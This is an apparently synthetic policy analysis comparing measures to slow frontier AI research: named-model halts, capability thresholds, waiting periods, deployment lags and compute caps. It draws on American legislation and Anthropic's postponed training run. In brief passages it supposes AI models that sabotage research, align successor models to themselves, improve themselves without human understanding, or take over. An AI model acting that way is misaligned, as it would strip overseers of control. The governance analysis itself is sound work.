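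An exemption can fix much of this, and the neatest one applies the capability limit to only one use. Lifland and colleagues propose capping the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research, which would leave customers free to use stronger ones. Exempting safety research is harder, because someone has to distinguish it from capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that auditors not try to make this distinction under a related rule, which would reserve part of each company's compute for safety. The company would instead have to publish nearly all the code and outputs from that compute, so it would gain little by hiding capabilities work there.

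Nobody can recall published weights, so no order can remove an open-weight model from every machine that holds a copy. This is a serious problem if the danger is misuse, since a small group with rented chips could do the harm. It matters much less for research speed, because only a few companies have enough chips for frontier research, and an inspector who can see what runs on those chips can tell whether they are running a forbidden open-weight model. Developers outside the order's reach could still use the model.

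A regulator may want to act before anyone has finished testing a model. It could presume that any model trained with more than a set amount of compute is above the capability line until tests show otherwise. The European Union's AI Act uses such a presumption, at 10^25 operations, to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties. Training compute is much easier to measure than ability, but the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to ten each year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. A year later, a developer could therefore match a model presumed dangerous with a third to a tenth of the compute. The compute threshold would have to fall just as fast, or serve only to decide which models the regulator tests first.

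### What the American texts would reach

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" by its capability level. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination in consultation with other officials. The definition names no company or model, so it could apply to a stopped model, its predecessor and a rival's model if each scored high enough.

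But the order gives the government no power to stop any of them. Developers can volunteer a model for assessment and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The same section expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The process covers models a developer hasn't yet released, so in practice it would miss a predecessor already on sale. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model could be excellent at AI research and stay below the threshold.

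In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) interpret the order as a sign that models with advanced hacking ability may need closer coordination between government and industry. The government couldn't enforce its capability-level definition, but ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an enforceable power to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models by name.

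The executive order also treats covered models as something defenders need. Another section directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A halt on every model above the threshold would take those models away from them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that is at least as capable as people at a wide variety of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate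 death penalty".

This definition sets a capability level but doesn't include a test for it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the banned systems as ones that exceed human cognitive ability, whereas the sponsors' summary includes systems that only match it. The difference is big because models already on sale match people at many tasks. The phrase about easy modification addresses the problem of better tools, but it would also cover any model that one good harness could raise to the banned level.

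The bill also lists "precursor" traits that would make a system subject to the ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has these traits. If so, the ban would cover the strongest model, its predecessor and rivals' models at once, and researchers would have to use a much older model. A court or agency would still have to decide how much of a trait a system must have to be banned.

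The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. During the pause, it would hardly matter which model researchers could use, because the work would be illegal. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would be a rule about use. In November, according to Reason, Casar called such a ban a priority for the next Congress.

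In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. To block a predecessor or a rival's model as well, the government would have to prove its case separately for each one. It would probably fail to block a predecessor, since months of use without a disaster make it hard to argue that a disaster is imminent.

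By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for stronger powers than that. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. In a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei writes that the government should be able to block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". The government would still decide on one model at a time, but through a defined administrative process instead of a court case, and it could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so poor.

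### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed speed limit restricts use. For a fixed time after a developer trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", nobody could use that model to make later frontier models more capable. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let an agency extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own as an experiment.

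Both versions cover only research meant to improve capabilities, so they exempt safety work. From the first day, staff could examine the new model's alignment or use it to strengthen the company's security, and customers could use it too. A waiting period therefore stops much less useful work than a halt does, but somebody has to judge what each project is for. Cleaner training data, for instance, could make a model both safer and more capable.

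To estimate the cost, suppose that a developer finishes a better model every 120 days and that research with its predecessor is 18% slower, as in the survey case. For any wait up to 120 days, the average loss of speed is:

loss = (waiting period ÷ 120 days) × 18%

| Waiting period | Share of the time spent on the predecessor | Average loss of speed | Progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 2% | 8 days' worth |
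| 60 days | 50% | 9% | 33 days' worth |
| 90 days | 75% | 14% | 49 days' worth |

The loss depends on how much models improve during the wait, so faster improvement would change these results a lot, while introducing smaller improvements more often would hardly change them. In the earlier illustration, where labour uplift falls from 10 to 4, research with the predecessor is 35% slower. The loss would then be 4% for a 14-day wait and 26% for a 90-day wait.

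Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which AI's help with research grows over time. It predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the wait is 14 days throughout, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions and are broadly in line with the table. The delays are longer for the later milestone, as we would expect if each new model helps research more than the last.

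Lifland's estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording would not guarantee this, because a developer could bring out a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, and argue that none was significantly more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a "deployment lag" as a rule that researchers may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old, or models no more capable than those the developer had trained that many months ago. Small improvements then add up, because each new model is compared with what the developer had at the earlier date and not with the previous model.

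A longer lag would slow research much more. Lifland and colleagues' best guess in August was that companies should use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. With a new model every four months, staff would always be two or three models behind. If each step back keeps 58% of the speedup, as in the survey case, research would run at an average of 1.23 times the unaided pace instead of 1.76, a loss of 30%. A lag also postpones the point at which AI can sabotage research or align the next model to itself. A two-week wait helps with that only if testers can recognise a model with these abilities in that time.

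The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that humans lose control after six more generations of Claude and that progress stops during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. But staff would keep working with the previous model. If that makes them 18% slower, the six waits would delay progress by only about 15 days.

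Häggström also criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. In the example, a developer that waited 90 days alone would fall about seven weeks of progress behind an equal rival each year. Amodei argues against accepting this because the rival might be less careful. Häggström replies that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. They disagree mostly about whether Anthropic's staying near the front makes a catastrophe less likely, which can't be settled by calculating speed.

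A waiting period is also hard to check from outside. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring. Even a rule that never mentions chips therefore needs a reliable record of how the company uses all of its chips.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights. No incident prompted the decision, and according to Lotz, Anthropic would wait longer if it had to. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers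 are rarely more than a few months apart.

In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues in the meantime with all of the existing models. In the survey case, getting the next model six weeks late sets research back by 18% of 42 days, or about a week. Anthropic would recover part of that, because the later run can use what its researchers discover while they wait. Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right, since the product may come out six weeks late, which matters to competitors, while the research behind it is delayed by only a few days.

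*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work that includes alignment. In Greenblatt's formula, a developer that loses a tenth of its capabilities researchers makes software progress about 6% more slowly while they are away. If the employees who moved are roughly a tenth of those teams and stay away for several months, moving them slows Anthropic more than postponing the pretraining run does.

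### Limiting compute for capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. This includes experiments, producing and filtering data, training more capable models, and running the agents that help with any of these. The limit would cover capabilities work on every model, so applying it wouldn't require telling models apart, and a company would gain nothing by moving chips from a restricted model to others, as OpenAI's researchers did in August.

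In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts out using 66% of its compute on capabilities and 19% on customers. Under a cap on compute for capabilities, those shares become 20% and 51%, and the company uses more compute for safety research and checking for misuse. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the point at which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year.

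Greenblatt's formula also gives a large effect. Going from 66% to 15% removes 77% of a company's capabilities compute. If experiment compute falls in the same proportion and staff keep their strongest model, research in the survey case slows from 1.76 to 1.07 times the unaided pace, a loss of about 40%. That is more than twice the loss from halting the strongest model. The loss could be larger at first, because the calculation assumes training runs grow as before and ignores the compute that agents use, while the cap would restrict both.

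The table compares the rules using the survey case. The named-model and capability-level rows assume that researchers end up with a model as good as Opus 4.6.

| Rule | Average speed | Whom it binds | Useful work it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.76 | Nobody | None |
| 14-day wait | 1.72 | Anthropic, by choice | Very little |
| 90-day wait | 1.52 | Every developer under the law | Capabilities research with the newest model |
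| Named-model order | 1.44, or more with a rival's model | The model's developer and users | Everything people do with that model |
| Capability-level order | 1.44 | Everyone within the order's reach | Products and safety work above the line, unless exempt |
| Nine-month lag | 1.23 | Every developer under the law | Capabilities research with recent models |
| 15% compute cap | 1.07 | Every company under the cap | Most capabilities research, and safety research that also improves capabilities |

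Research under the compute cap eventually rises above 1.07, because the cap is a share of a company's total compute and the amount it allows grows with that total. If compute triples every year, as Kwa estimates, a company under a 15% cap has as much capabilities compute after about 16 months as it had before the cap. That fits reasonably well with a one-year delay, since the cap doesn't set back the researchers or what they know. Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

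Enforcement would begin with a log of every job on the company's chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work, so that outsiders could judge whether the label was fair.

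Dean and Larsen believe that auditors using additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. If this means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. The survey case would then run at 1.19 instead of 1.07. They also worry about compute outside the company. For instance, a developer might buy agent time from a rival, which would report that compute as serving customers.

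Capabilities research is also hard to define exactly, as Dean and Larsen concede. They include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, so much alignment research would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 15%. A narrower definition would spare that alignment research but make it easier for companies to relabel capabilities research as something else.

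Amodei would rather block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A developer with good safeguards could then continue at full speed. Lifland and colleagues also think it would be ideal to limit risk itself, for example to less than 1% existential risk per month, but they warn that risk assessment is subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it. Counting chip-hours leaves an auditor much less room for argument than assessing risk does.

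*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides some evidence against cutting capabilities research. Gan, an economist, models a developer that can take extra compute for safety from either customers or capabilities research. When full-speed development would end in catastrophe 75% of the time, taking the compute from customers, most of it early, lowers the risk to 51%. The best rule tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers it by less than one percentage point more. But the regulator in the model has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone, which limits how much any rule can delay development. Delay is the main benefit that Dean and Larsen expect from their cap, so the model is a poor test of their proposal.

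A developer could also face both a compute cap and a lag. elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run. With a 15% cap and a 90-day lag, research in the survey case runs at about 0.94 times the speed it would have with no AI help and all of the developer's chips.
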